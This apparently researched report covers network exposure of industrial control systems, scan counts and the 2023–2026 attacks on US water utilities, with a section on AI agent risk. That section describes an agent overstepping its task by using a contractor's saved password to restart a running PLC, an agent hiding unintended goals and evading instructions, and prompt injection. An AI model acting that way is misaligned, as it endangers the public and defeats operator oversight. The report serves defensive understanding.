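# Network exposure of critical infrastructure and the risk from autonomous AI systems

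## Industrial control systems, the networks that reach them, and AI agents

An industrial control system is the set of computers, controllers and sensors that runs a physical process, such as pumping water, switching electric power or keeping a furnace at the right temperature. Power grids, water works, hospitals and factories depend on these systems. Early ones had no connection to anything outside the plant, so an outsider had to enter the plant to interfere with them. Operators have since linked the equipment to their offices, to their suppliers and in some cases directly to the public internet. Hostile states, criminals and activists have used those links to interfere with pumps, lock staff out of their screens and cut off electricity. Network exposure is the extent to which outsiders can reach the equipment through such links. AI is also relevant because some AI systems can now move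 through computer networks for many steps without a person directing each one.

Engineers also use a wider term, operational technology (OT), for all hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, includes building ventilation and door-access systems in OT alongside industrial control systems. Information technology (IT) means an organisation's ordinary office computers, servers and accounts.

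### From the water tank to the billing office

A small, unstaffed station that pumps drinking water into a hilltop tank is an example of an industrial control system. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, breakers or motors. The PLC's program compares the reading with a few target values, called set points. For example, it may start the pump when the level drops below three metres and stop it at five. It does this by sending a command to an actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, which here is the switch for the pump motor. The sensor then sends a new reading and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this cycle a control loop, and according to NIST, one pass can take anything from milliseconds to minutes.

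The operator display, or human-machine interface (HMI), is the screen staff use to monitor and control the process. They can read the tank level, start a pump by hand or change a set point. Some products combine the display and the PLC in one unit.

A utility with forty such stations runs them from a control room instead of keeping a person at each. A server there collects readings from every PLC at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples) over radio, telephone line, cable, satellite or a mobile network, and it can send back new set points. This arrangement is called SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. Alongside the server there is usually a historian, which is a database of past readings, and an engineering workstation, where technicians write programs for the PLCs and load them, so anyone who controls that workstation can change how the pumps run.

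A utility's office network handles email and customer billing and connects staff laptops. In many utilities it is also linked to the control room, so that managers can see production figures.

Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants also have a safety system with its own sensors and logic, which brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. Builders traditionally kept this system air-gapped, meaning it had no network connection to anything else. NIST notes that some newer designs let the safety system communicate with other systems, which is convenient for operators but weakens the separation. At the pumping station, the last protection may be only an overflow pipe and a technician who can drive to the site.

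### Why operators connected the equipment

The most obvious reason for utilities to control equipment remotely is distance. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony to a House subcommittee for the Government Accountability Office (the audit office of the US Congress), David Hinchman (2026) counted more than 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems in the United States, many of them spread over large areas. Remote control lets staff operate pumps without driving to each one. It also helps utilities cope with workforce shortages, which Hinchman lists among the sector's ongoing problems.

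Suppliers also need access to control systems. A town rarely programs its own PLCs and instead hires an integrator, a contractor that installs and maintains control equipment for many operators. In IBM's *Do you show up on Shodan?*, the security analyst David McMillen describes a typical municipality with one contractor for the water controls, another for building automation and a third for traffic signals, each with its own connection and privileges. The town may not know every connection that reaches its equipment. The other reason to connect control systems is to send data to the office. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance issued in 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its foreign partners, lists benefits of connection, including live analysis of the process and maintenance that catches a failing part before it breaks.

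As standard networking became cheaper, it replaced the special-purpose wiring and message formats of older plants. Control equipment came to resemble office equipment and lost most of its natural isolation.

### Controllers that obey any machine

Modbus is one of the oldest and most widespread industrial protocols (agreed formats for messages between machines). According to *Internet-Exposed Modbus*, a notice from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, water utilities use it to run pumps, valves and treatment processes. Each short message identifies a device, an operation (read or write) and a location in the device's memory that represents something physical, such as a valve's position or a motor's state. The classic format has no place for a password or a signature, so a PLC that receives a well-formed command to stop a pump has no way to check whether the control room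 sent it, and stops the pump.

The designers assumed a closed network on which every connected machine was authorized. That was reasonable for a serial cable inside a locked building, but the assumption fails once somebody installs a mobile-network router in the cabinet.

*2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a survey for the security company Bitsight, finds the same gap as in Modbus in many of the 15 protocols or device types it covers, all common in critical infrastructure. These include a main protocol for controlling electrical substations, the dominant one for building automation, and older versions of the one that Siemens PLCs use. Secure variants exist for almost all of them, but few operators use them, even though the first secure versions are more than two decades old, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), as the trade publication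 MeriTalk reported in February 2026.

CISA interviewed operators about the slow adoption of secure protocols, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises their answers. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. Some protective equipment in substations must receive its messages within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that older devices would miss that limit if they also had to check signatures. Digital certificates expire, and an expired one might cause a device to discard a safety message. Many operators also took "secure" to mean encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. A signature alone would stop a stranger's command, because it proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, and it would leave the message readable.

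Signatures would let PLCs reject commands from unauthorized machines, but they would not stop an intruder who takes over an authorized one. Still, as long as most PLCs accept unsigned commands, anyone who gets onto the control network has usually done the hard part of taking control of the equipment.

### Equipment that outlives its security

NIST estimates that OT stays in service for 10 to 15 years "and sometimes longer", compared with three to five years for office computers. Umbelino gives 20 to 30 years for hardware that uses these protocols. The two estimates are compatible if Umbelino's describes longer-lived equipment, and IBM similarly reports that municipal controllers can run for 20 years or more.

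Replacing a controller that works is hard to justify. It can require new engineering, a shutdown, tests and a regulator's review, and a water utility must weigh the large cost against that of keeping the water clean. Updating the old controller is not much easier. The vendor and the operator both have to test a software change before installation, and the operator must plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Some control software runs on operating systems whose makers no longer fix flaws. Some devices lack the memory for added security functions, and some vendors withdraw support if the customer installs anything they have not approved. Operators who could update sometimes choose not to, which NCSC calls "self-established obsolescence".

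### Five routes to the equipment

Direct internet exposure is the shortest route to an industrial control system. An internet-exposed device answers connections from anywhere on the public internet, often because an installer fitted a cellular router so that staff could connect remotely. Forescout (2026), a security company, examined 22 exposed hosts while studying one campaign of attacks and found 19 of them behind cellular routers on a single mobile carrier's network. Search engines such as Shodan index whatever answers on the internet, so an attacker can look for a type of controller first and work out afterwards which town owns it, and being small and obscure does not protect an operator. Researchers who scan the internet find well over a hundred thousand exposed industrial devices.

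An intruder can also take a longer route through the office network. They take over an ordinary computer, perhaps through a deceptive email, and then move to other machines in the same organisation, which security specialists call lateral movement. If the utility has connected its office and control networks, the intruder can eventually reach the control room. Segmentation, which divides a network into parts with few, controlled connections between them, is largely meant to prevent this.

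A supplier's or remote-access link can reach a control system without passing through the office network. The weak point is often a remote-support service, a forgotten modem or a contractor's shared password. According to a July 2026 FBI notice cited by IBM, water utilities in at least seven states reported attacks, and similar third-party network set-ups may have let the attackers reuse a method that had worked on one customer against the next. A common remedy is a jump host, a guarded machine through which all remote access to a protected network must pass.

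People can carry malware across even an air gap on portable media and laptops. For example, Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, could spread by USB stick. Umbelino recounts that once it was on an engineering workstation, it replaced part of the Siemens programming software and inserted its own instructions into sessions that the PLC already trusted.

The remaining route needs no break-in, because the operator itself gives a software system access to the equipment. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies published in December 2025, describes how operators are doing this with AI. Models that predict failures from sensor data already run close to the machinery, and some vendors build AI into devices that may need an internet connection to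 function. Language models mostly stay on the business side, working on data that operators export from the plant. The agencies want to keep language models separate from the plant, and they recommend that the plant push data out without giving the AI a standing connection back in. They also recommend that a human stay involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They warn about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the model will read, which could let an attacker use whatever access the operator gave the software.

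Real intrusions combine these routes. A contractor's laptop may pick up malware on the contractor's office network and then connect to a customer's plant over a legitimate link.

### Four steps to physical harm

To harm people through an industrial control system, an attacker has to reach the equipment, gain control of it, know the process well enough to misuse it, and cause an effect that safety systems and staff do not quickly undo. Attacks have ended at each of these steps.

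The town of Lockney, Texas, said it had stopped intruders in January 2024 before they reached its water system. In nearby Hale Center, the firewall, which filters traffic into the network, logged about 37,000 login attempts in four days. An attack stopped at this stage takes up some of the defenders' attention but does little other harm.

In November 2023 an Iran-affiliated group gained control of a PLC at a Pennsylvania water utility. The intruders probably got in because the device was on the open internet with poor password protection, according to CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023). Workers halted pumping at one station for a time but were able to run the system by hand, according to Hinchman.

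Many intruders do not understand the industrial processes they try to disrupt. *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure*, a December 2025 advisory from the FBI, CISA and NSA, describes politically motivated groups that get into operator displays through weak passwords and change whatever settings the screen offers. The agencies judge that these groups often misunderstand the processes and cannot predict what their changes will do. Operators usually lose their view of the process for a while and take over by hand. The groups' ignorance makes serious harm unlikely and hard to aim, but they could still cause it by chance, and they have already caused some physical damage.

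In Muleshoe, another Texas town, the January 2024 attack caused the municipal water system to overflow. Officials ended the episode by shutting down the affected system and switching to manual operation. Recovery from such attacks therefore depends heavily on staff who can still run a plant without its computers, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode those skills.

Estimates of AI's effect are likely to depend heavily on how long the middle steps of an attack take. *Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate* (2019) divides an attack on a complex plant into stages that run from access through discovery and control to damage, and allows months or years for discovery and control alone. That delay gives defenders their best chance to notice odd behaviour in the process before anything breaks, but it may be shrinking. *PCaaD* (2021) treats the attacker's lack of "process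 comprehension" as the main remaining obstacle once access exists, and shows ways around part of it. An attacker can use standard building blocks in a PLC's program to learn remotely what the controller does and which values matter, and software can automate both the discovery and the manipulation. The paper predates capable language models, which can also read the manuals, diagrams and program listings that an attacker would otherwise need an engineer to interpret.

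### What an AI agent is, and three ways it could be involved

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a command line or browser to pursue a goal over many steps. A surrounding program gives the model the goal and a list of tools. The model writes an action, such as a command to list the machines on a network, and the program runs it and returns the output. The model then chooses its next action based on that output, and this repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit. A PLC also acts without a person, but it follows a rule that an engineer wrote. Nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, because each one depends on what the agent has just read.

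A person could use such an agent to carry out an attack, relying on it for speed, patience or skill that they lack. Prompt injection is another case of this, even when the utility operates the agent, because an outsider has chosen the agent's goal.

An agent could also exceed its task without anyone telling it to. Suppose a utility asks an agent to find out why one station's readings no longer reach the office. The agent finds a contractor's saved password, uses it to log in to the PLC, and tries to clear the fault by restarting the PLC while the pump is running. No one intended harm, and the agent may have started with legitimate access to much of the network.

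Finally, an agent could pursue its own aims against its operators. Training would have left the model with a goal that its developers did not intend, and the agent would act on that goal while hiding this from its operators. Unlike an agent that has merely overstepped, which stops when clearly told to, this agent would try to get around the instruction.

A controller that acts on any well-formed message responds the same way in all three cases, and its own records may show only a valid command. Investigators would have to get any further detail from the agent's logs. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise operators to log an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from those of staff and other machines.

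## How many industrial controllers can be reached from the internet

Direct internet exposure is the only route to industrial equipment that outsiders can measure at scale, because anyone can contact every public address and record what responds. Several organisations do this continuously. Their totals for industrial equipment range from about 60,000 to almost 20 million, mainly because they count different things. The two main recent series, from the security companies Censys and Bitsight, are at about 134,000 and 180,000, and neither is growing quickly.

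### How a scan recognises a controller

IPv4, the older and still the most common kind of internet address, allows about four billion addresses, few enough for a program to try them all. IPinfo's *France's Supermarket Fridges Were Vulnerable Online for Months* (2026) describes a weekly scan in which a program connects to the ports that websites usually use (a port is a numbered channel on which a computer answers) and records each reply. On 6 and 7 October 2026, the scan received the control panel for one make of supermarket refrigeration equipment from 2,528 addresses.

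To find PLCs, a scanner sends an opening message in an industrial protocol and checks whether the reply follows the same protocol. Controllers made by Rockwell Automation, which are common in North America, respond to an identity request with the maker's name, model and firmware version. They do not require a password first, according to Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026). Censys and Shodan store such replies, so a researcher can count controllers without contacting them.

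An open port does not show that a host (a machine that answers at an internet address) is an industrial controller. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026), an analysis for the security company Flare, reports a Shodan search for US hosts using the port on which Rockwell controllers normally reply. The search returned 62,060 hosts, of which only about 1,950 had any product label. The others included web servers, home routers and a webcam. Some were probably controllers that Shodan had failed to label, but a count of open ports would still have been far too high.

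### The totals and their units

Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts an average of about 134,000 hosts running industrial services in early 2026, up roughly 4% from about 129,000 in 2024. More than 40,000 of them are in the United States.

Umbelino of Bitsight counts the unique internet addresses that respond in any of 15 industrial protocols each month. The count stayed around 180,000 in 2025. For the 13 protocols that Bitsight had also tracked throughout 2024, the count peaked in January 2025 and then stayed around 170,000, although the earlier trend had suggested it would exceed 200,000. SecurityWeek's *ICS Security* reports a lower count from Shodan of roughly 110,000 systems in November 2024.

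A much broader definition gives a much larger count. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) describes a study by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory that identified 19.6 million exposed OT devices and services at 1.77 million addresses in 2024. Building-management products were prominent, and ordinary web ports accounted for the largest volumes. The number of devices and services more than quadrupled in a year, while the number of addresses rose by 42%. Most of the increase therefore came from identifying more devices and services at each address. That could be due to better detection as much as to new equipment.

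Kopriva (2024), in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, compared three scanning services at the same time, so their counts do not differ because of date. Censys listed 237,200 industrial systems, Shodan 111,100 and Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans for security problems, 61,700. The Censys figure included devices that used none of the common industrial protocols, and it fell to 106,200, close to Shodan's, when Kopriva restricted the search to those protocols. Most of the remaining gap to Shadowserver came from Modbus. Censys detected 54,770 devices using that protocol, Shodan 33,036 and Shadowserver about 6,300, so the highest count was more than eight times the lowest.

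Changes of unit can also create a false trend. Censys' November 2024 press release, *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024), counted services, and one host can run several. Comparing that figure with the 134,000 hosts of 2026 would suggest a fall, but the company's own comparison of hosts shows a rise.

The rise is small enough to depend on how the data are cleaned. In July 2026 Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported a Censys count of 138,000. On 27 August Censys removed hosts that were probably not real industrial devices (Censys, 2026), which lowered the count to 134,000 and removed almost half of the growth it had first published. It is safer to conclude that exposure has stayed roughly level than that it is climbing.

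Some of the false devices are "honeypots", computers that security researchers and companies set up to imitate industrial equipment so they can attract and study attackers. Bitsight filters out the ones it knows, but Umbelino expects some to slip through. Cheek found 42 supposed US controllers that shared one serial number and ran on rented cloud servers, whereas real controllers have unique serial numbers and sit at physical sites. Together with a second cluster of 15, these decoys made up more than a third of the apparent devices in one Rockwell product family, but only a few percent of all the Rockwell hosts in the collection. Decoys can therefore distort a narrow count much more than a broad one.

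### One make of controller, counted several ways

Several companies counted Rockwell controllers within a few days of each other, so their counts are a good test of how much the method matters. A series of attacks on water utilities that used these controllers prompted the counts. The FBI and EPA (2026) announced the attacks on 30 July 2026, and Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) updated the company's April count the same day.

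| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted | World | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Censys | Hosts whose reply names Rockwell as the maker | 5,219 | 3,891 |
| 30 July | Censys | The same | 4,148 | 2,945 |
| 3 August | Forescout | Shodan entries whose reply names Rockwell as the maker | 4,407 | 2,844 |
| Late July | Cheek | Shodan entries with a Rockwell product label | not given | 1,610 |

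The Censys count of 30 July and Forescout's count for the United States agree to within 4%, although they rely on different scanners. Cheek's figure is 43% below Forescout's, although both used Shodan. Cheek attributes the gap with Censys to differences in what each scanner reaches and how it interprets replies. Forescout's result suggests that interpretation matters more, since Shodan evidently had the missing replies but had not labelled them with the product name.

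These figures count hosts, not sites. Mobile carriers tend to give neighbouring addresses to devices that a customer activates together, and Cheek used this to estimate how many sites the hosts represent. In a sample of 434 US hosts, merging close neighbours left 285 groups, or one for every 1.52 hosts. That ratio gives roughly 1,900 sites for the 2,945 US hosts in the Censys count. Cheek estimates, with moderate confidence, that between 1,600 and 2,100 are reachable at any moment. The sample was not random, and neighbouring addresses can belong to unrelated customers. The method also cannot distinguish a site with five controllers from one with a single controller and four modems.

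Of the 4,131 hosts in the Censys data that returned a Rockwell identity, 1,503 ran management software for one of two makes of cellular router. In these cases, the router responds at the public address and forwards messages to a controller behind it. An operator who secures only the controller may leave the router's login page open to the internet.

The number of controllers found also depends on how long researchers collect data. Cheek found 1,512 US controllers at a single point in time, after removing suspected decoys, and 2,810 over a month. Changing addresses could explain the difference, because a device that moves is counted more than once. Umbelino considers this a serious problem for industrial counts and reports monthly totals instead of yearly ones to limit it. However, Cheek tracked serial numbers and models and found that only 28 of 2,623 devices had moved to another address.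 The rest of the difference seems to come from controllers whose links go down and come back. Both findings can be true, since Cheek studied one make in one country for a month and Umbelino's data cover the world. An operator who checks for exposed equipment only once may do so while the link is down and wrongly conclude that there is none.

Scanning for longer would still miss some early Allen-Bradley controllers (Rockwell's brand), because they use a protocol that predates the one in all these counts. Cheek searched for the older protocol separately and found 41 US hosts, 34 of them absent from the main data. The number is small, but this equipment is among the oldest still in service.

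Forescout's longer series suggests progress in reducing exposure. Using Shodan throughout, the company found 7,814 exposed Rockwell controllers in March 2020 and 4,169 in June 2026, a fall of 47%. In 2018, 2024 and 2026, Rockwell warned customers not to connect controllers directly to the internet.

Short-term changes are harder to interpret. The Censys count fell by 1,071 hosts between April and July 2026, and 946 of those were in the United States. On the day of the April count, US agencies warned of Iranian-affiliated attacks on Rockwell controllers, so owners may have disconnected them in response. But Shodan's count rose by 238 between June and early August, and Cheek points out that two snapshots cannot show whether owners removed equipment or it was temporarily offline.

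### Where the exposed equipment is

North America has about 38% of the world's exposed industrial hosts. The United States alone has 32%, about as many as all of Europe. Turkey has the next most of any country, with fewer than 10,000. Asia's share grew from 22% in 2024 to 25% in early 2026, while Europe's fell from 36.5% to 32%. The number of exposed hosts in Europe also fell, from about 47,000 to about 43,000, although the world total rose a little.

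France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85% of Europe's decline. Censys suggests that European regulation may have contributed, including NIS2, an EU directive that sets security duties for operators of important services, but says that the data do not establish this. That caution is justified because the directive covers the whole EU, yet Umbelino found that Modbus exposure in 2025 fell by 42% in Belgium while it rose by 86% in Portugal and 56% in the Netherlands. Even in Belgium, exposure through the main building-automation protocol rose by 80%. The directive may still have had some effect, since uneven enforcement could produce this pattern.

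A mobile carrier could also cause a sudden fall in measured exposure by moving its customers behind shared addresses, which would hide their equipment from scanners even if no operator had changed anything. To attribute a fall to the regulation, researchers would need to show that exposure fell when national rules took effect and that the operators subject to them disconnected more equipment than others did.

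A large country will have more exposed equipment partly because it has more equipment. No one knows how many industrial devices each country has, so Umbelino divides the number of exposures by the energy that industry consumes. Portugal has 1,100 exposures and the United Kingdom has 2,600, but relative to industrial energy use, Portugal's figure is about four times as high. Lithuania is far above every other country in the comparison, and the United States drops towards the bottom. Energy use is a rough substitute for the number of devices, because it makes a country with a few energy-intensive steelworks look safer than one with many small factories.

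The kind of exposed equipment also differs by region. SecurityWeek reports that protocols for building automation and fuel-tank gauges are more common among exposed systems in North America, while Modbus, the Siemens PLC protocol and a protocol for controlling power grids are more common in Europe. Regions with similar totals can therefore face different risks. Where a manufacturer sells its equipment also affects where exposed devices are found. For example, Greece, Spain, Italy and Austria together have 86% of the 4,117 exposed hosts that Censys identified as one popular Siemens model.

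Maps of exposed equipment within a country are much less reliable. Cheek found that Verizon's mobile addresses mostly appear to be in a handful of US towns where the carrier's traffic joins the internet. A state may therefore appear to have many exposed pumps only because it contains one of those towns.

### Why finders often cannot warn the owner

About 70% of the exposed industrial hosts Censys observes are on consumer and mobile networks, a share that has barely changed in two and a half years. Verizon's mobile network alone carries 10% of all exposed industrial hosts and 27.5% of exposed operator displays, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026), an account of the full Censys report published that October. A researcher who finds an exposed controller can normally look up and contact whoever registered its address. For hosts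 on these networks that is the telephone company, which does not run the equipment or decide how the controller is set up, so the warning may never reach the utility that does.

Even strong clues may not settle who owns a host. Forescout found 15 hosts in one Minnesota city with neighbouring addresses, similar serial numbers and identical map coordinates. A group of that size would fit the city's water utility, which has two treatment plants and 20 wells, but nothing in the replies confirmed that the equipment belonged to it. Cheek found a small minority of hosts on networks registered to municipalities, where the lookup does give the owner's name.

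Cheek judges, with moderate confidence, that integrators and suppliers installed a substantial share of these devices and that operators' inventories omit them. A utility that receives a warning may therefore not recognise the device as its own. Shops have the same problem. The head of the French chain Coopérative U said that its stores get the Danfoss refrigeration system through their refrigeration contractors, not from Danfoss itself.

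Events in France suggest that owners can act quickly once they know of a risk. Attackers disrupted refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets on the night of 11 October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *France* (2026) reports that the number of exposed French Danfoss control panels then fell from 1,825 to 537 in three days, a drop of 71%. Censys found that the share running each group of software versions hardly changed, which indicates that operators disconnected the panels rather than updating them. However, these operators were responding to an attack, and some may have had a reason to stay connected. IPinfo notes that the French cybersecurity agency told operators to check their insurance terms before cutting off the data that the controllers send to contractors.

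Umbelino wants internet providers to look for industrial protocols on their own networks and notify the affected customers. This seems promising because providers, unlike outside scanners, know who pays for each connection. If an integrator pays the bill, the warning would go to the integrator, which at least knows where it installed the modem. Manufacturers can help too. Schneider Electric already works with Bitsight to find and alert customers with exposed equipment.

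Attackers who only want to disrupt whatever they find don't need to know who owns a device. In a SANS Institute survey on AI threats to industrial systems, described in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), 39% of respondents said they had seen automated scanning and exploitation of exposed operational technology (OT) devices. The survey's author, Michael Hoffman, argues that AI-enabled scanning has ended the protection that obscure equipment once had, although search engines such as Shodan had already removed much of it. AI probably makes more difference after the scan, since a model can read thousands of replies, guess what each device does and match it to a likely owner. Defenders could use the same ability to find people to warn.

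### What a count cannot show

A controller's reply to a scan gives its make and model but usually not what it controls. The same model could run a town's wells or a decorative fountain. Operator displays can reveal more because the screen may show the process being controlled. SecurityWeek reported that Censys associated 34% of exposed displays using one manufacturer's protocol with water systems and 23% with agriculture. These shares do not apply to PLCs in general.

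A reply also doesn't prove that a device will accept commands from anyone who connects. Cheek could not determine from the stored replies whether a controller had a password or what process it ran. Some Rockwell models have a physical switch that staff can set to "run", and Censys says remote users cannot override it. The published counts don't show how many owners use this setting. The evidence is clearer for fuel-tank gauges. Umbelino reports that Bitsight found thousands online, most with no login.

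An intruder may not need to know anything about industrial protocols, because more than 80% of the hosts in the Censys count also run an ordinary service, such as a web page or a remote command line, that may be easier to break into. Industrial counts may also miss some exposed computers in control rooms. ITPro's *Researchers warn millions of RDP and VNC servers are wide open* reports that Forescout found 1.8 million servers for one common type of remote-desktop software, which lets a person operate a distant computer through its screen, and 1.6 million for another. Some of these servers were probably decoys, and Forescout could assign only 91,000 of the first type and 29,000 of the second to an industry. It is unknown how many of the rest control machinery.

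A scan also misses equipment that has no public address but sits behind a poorly protected office network. The study by Palo Alto Networks and its partners reports that more than 70% of attacks on OT begin in IT systems. Palo Alto sells products that guard the boundary between the two, so it has a commercial interest in that finding, but the SANS survey also points to routes that scanners cannot count. In 2026, 30% named supply-chain compromise as an initial way in, and 24% named removable media such as USB drives. Internet-reachable devices were named by 44%, up from 33% a year earlier.

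## Attacks on exposed controllers at US water utilities, 2023 to 2026

Intruders have repeatedly interfered with American water supplies through exposed controllers of the kind that scanners count. They did so in late 2023, again from March 2026, and most widely in the last week of July 2026. Each time, they connected directly to programmable logic controllers (PLCs) over the internet, without having to break into an office network first.

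### Unitronics controllers, from November 2023

In November 2023, the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in Pennsylvania, lost control of a PLC to attackers. The PLC regulated water pressure at a booster station, and Contractor's *Wave of Cyberattacks Targets Nation's Water Infrastructure* reports that the attackers disabled it without affecting the safety of the drinking water. The device had a built-in operator display and was made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. McLaughlin (2026) writes in the NPR report *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that the attackers made the machines show anti-Israel messages during the war between Israel and Hamas. They seem to have chosen the utility because an Israeli company made its equipment.

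The campaign that hit Aliquippa compromised at least 75 devices in several sectors, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and other agencies. The agencies attribute the campaign to CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of the country's armed forces.

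The group also overwrote the controllers' valid ladder logic, a graphical language often used to program PLCs that resembles a wiring diagram, with its own. The agencies were still seeing the malicious code in 2026. Overwriting the programs gave the group full control of the devices, the second of the four steps to physical harm. But overwriting a whole program does not require knowing what the old one did, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the group understood the processes it interrupted.

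### Stolen and altered programs, from March 2026

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By March, an Iranian-affiliated group was disrupting PLCs in American local government, water and energy organisations. The agencies published their advisory on 7 April and expanded it on 22 July. They think the hostilities probably caused the escalation. Some of the internet addresses the group used had been active since January 2025, so it was operating well before the war, but the dates do not show when it first reached any particular victim.

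The attackers rented servers abroad and connected to badly configured controllers with the manufacturers' own programming software, which plant engineers also use. The targets included controllers made by Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens. The agencies stress that they are not warning of a new flaw in these products.

The group then copied the controllers' project files to its own machines. A project file contains a PLC's program and settings, so an attacker can learn from it much of what *PCaaD* called process comprehension, such as which input is the tank level and which reading triggers a shutdown. In the 2023 attacks, the group had simply overwritten such programs.

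After taking the files, the attackers changed or deleted parts of the logic and falsified data on operator displays. At one US victim, the FBI found a program that still did its normal work but also contained added instructions that overrode the ones keeping the process within safe limits. The agencies report that the changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without alerting anyone. The July update warns operators to check reusable blocks of code in particular. A program can call one block from many places, so a small edit there can have wide effects and is easy to miss in a check of the main program.

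This campaign reached the third step at one or more victims, because an attacker must know roughly what a safety limit does in order to override it and leave the rest working. There is less evidence for the fourth step. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, and EPA (2026) also reports wiped configurations and tampering with sensors through software. Neither source describes injuries or contaminated water. The FBI has not named the victim with the altered safety logic or disclosed whether it was a water utility.

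### Why altered logic is more dangerous than a lockout

At the pumping station described earlier, the pump should stop when the tank reaches five metres. If an intruder changes the PLC's password and cuts its connection, the control room loses its readings, so staff know at once that something is wrong and send a technician. If the intruder instead removes the five-metre limit and makes the display show a steady four metres, staff see a normal reading while the pump keeps running and the tank overflows.

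An overflowing tank is mostly a nuisance, but the same method could hide a dangerous dose of chemicals at a treatment plant. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026), "No alerts fire and the process can enter an unsafe condition without anyone knowing." The display, the alarm and the automatic shutdown often depend on the same PLC program, so one set of changes can defeat them all. Manual operation then offers no protection, because operators have no reason to switch to it.

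A gauge on the tank or a laboratory test of the water does not depend on the PLC and would still give a correct reading, although perhaps hours later. According to McLaughlin, water operators also doubt that an outsider could easily poison a supply remotely. One operator in Vermont worried more that someone could burst a pipe by making the pressure swing. Still, Iranian attackers appear to have considered contamination. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists an attempt in April 2020 to raise chlorine levels in Israeli water.

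Altered logic is also harder to clean up. The FBI and its partners warn that a backup may already contain the malicious changes. They recommend setting the physical switch to "run" on controllers that have one, but this also locks in the current program, so an operator who turns the switch before checking the program could preserve the attacker's changes.

### The lockouts of July 2026

On Monday 27 July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, found that the treatment plant's pump was not working. Crews took the plant offline, and the city asked residents to save water while it used a reserve in a local tank. Once workers took manual control of the pump, they restored the flow within a couple of hours.

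The town then learned from state officials that attackers had interfered with more than 30 Minnesota water systems on 26 and 27 July. Maple Plain, near Minneapolis, briefly declared a state of emergency. In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, a pumping station failed in the middle of the night and officials told customers to boil their water. The Georgia utility serves 300,000 people, according to Digi24's *De ce nu poate cea mai bogată țară din lume*, a Romanian summary of an article in *The Economist*.

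The FBI and EPA report that the intruders changed the network addresses of two older Rockwell controller models, so that displays and other equipment could no longer find them, and set new passwords that locked the owners out. Some utilities lost only their readings, while others also lost equipment function, and the reported effects include flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a utility may tell customers to boil their water before any test has found contamination.

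These attackers reached the fourth step, a physical effect, almost without the third. They could disconnect a controller without knowing what it did, but they could not choose the result. The FBI and EPA explain that the damage depended on the controller's model, its job, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Locking a PLC that only reported a tank level left the town without those readings, while locking one that ran a pump could leave it without water. In most of the publicly described cases, staff undid the effect within hours or days.

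However, at least one organisation noticed that the ladder logic differed across several of its sites and then found modified project files. The FBI and EPA have not described what the changes did, but such tampering is closer to the campaign that began in March than to a simple lockout.

Estimates of the size of the July wave differ in what they count. On 30 July the FBI and EPA knew of incidents in at least seven states. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* cites unnamed sources for its higher count. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces a CSIS tally of 51 attacks in five states: 36 in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama. In late August CISA published the first federal figure, which SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone,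 CISA Confirms* (2026) reports as more than 100 exposed water systems targeted during July.

CSIS writes that the attacks "impacted" 100 municipalities, but not all of them necessarily had their systems disrupted. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, says in PBS News' *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states* that the attackers caused disruption in only a very small number of cases. However, Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told NPR that he could not recall so many targets being hit at once with an effect on operations, and that he knew of victims outside the water sector.

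### How one method worked at many sites

The FBI and EPA found similar third-party set-ups at several victims, and CISA's later account gives an idea of them. Many of the controllers connected directly to a cellular modem, with no firewall or gateway in between (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*).

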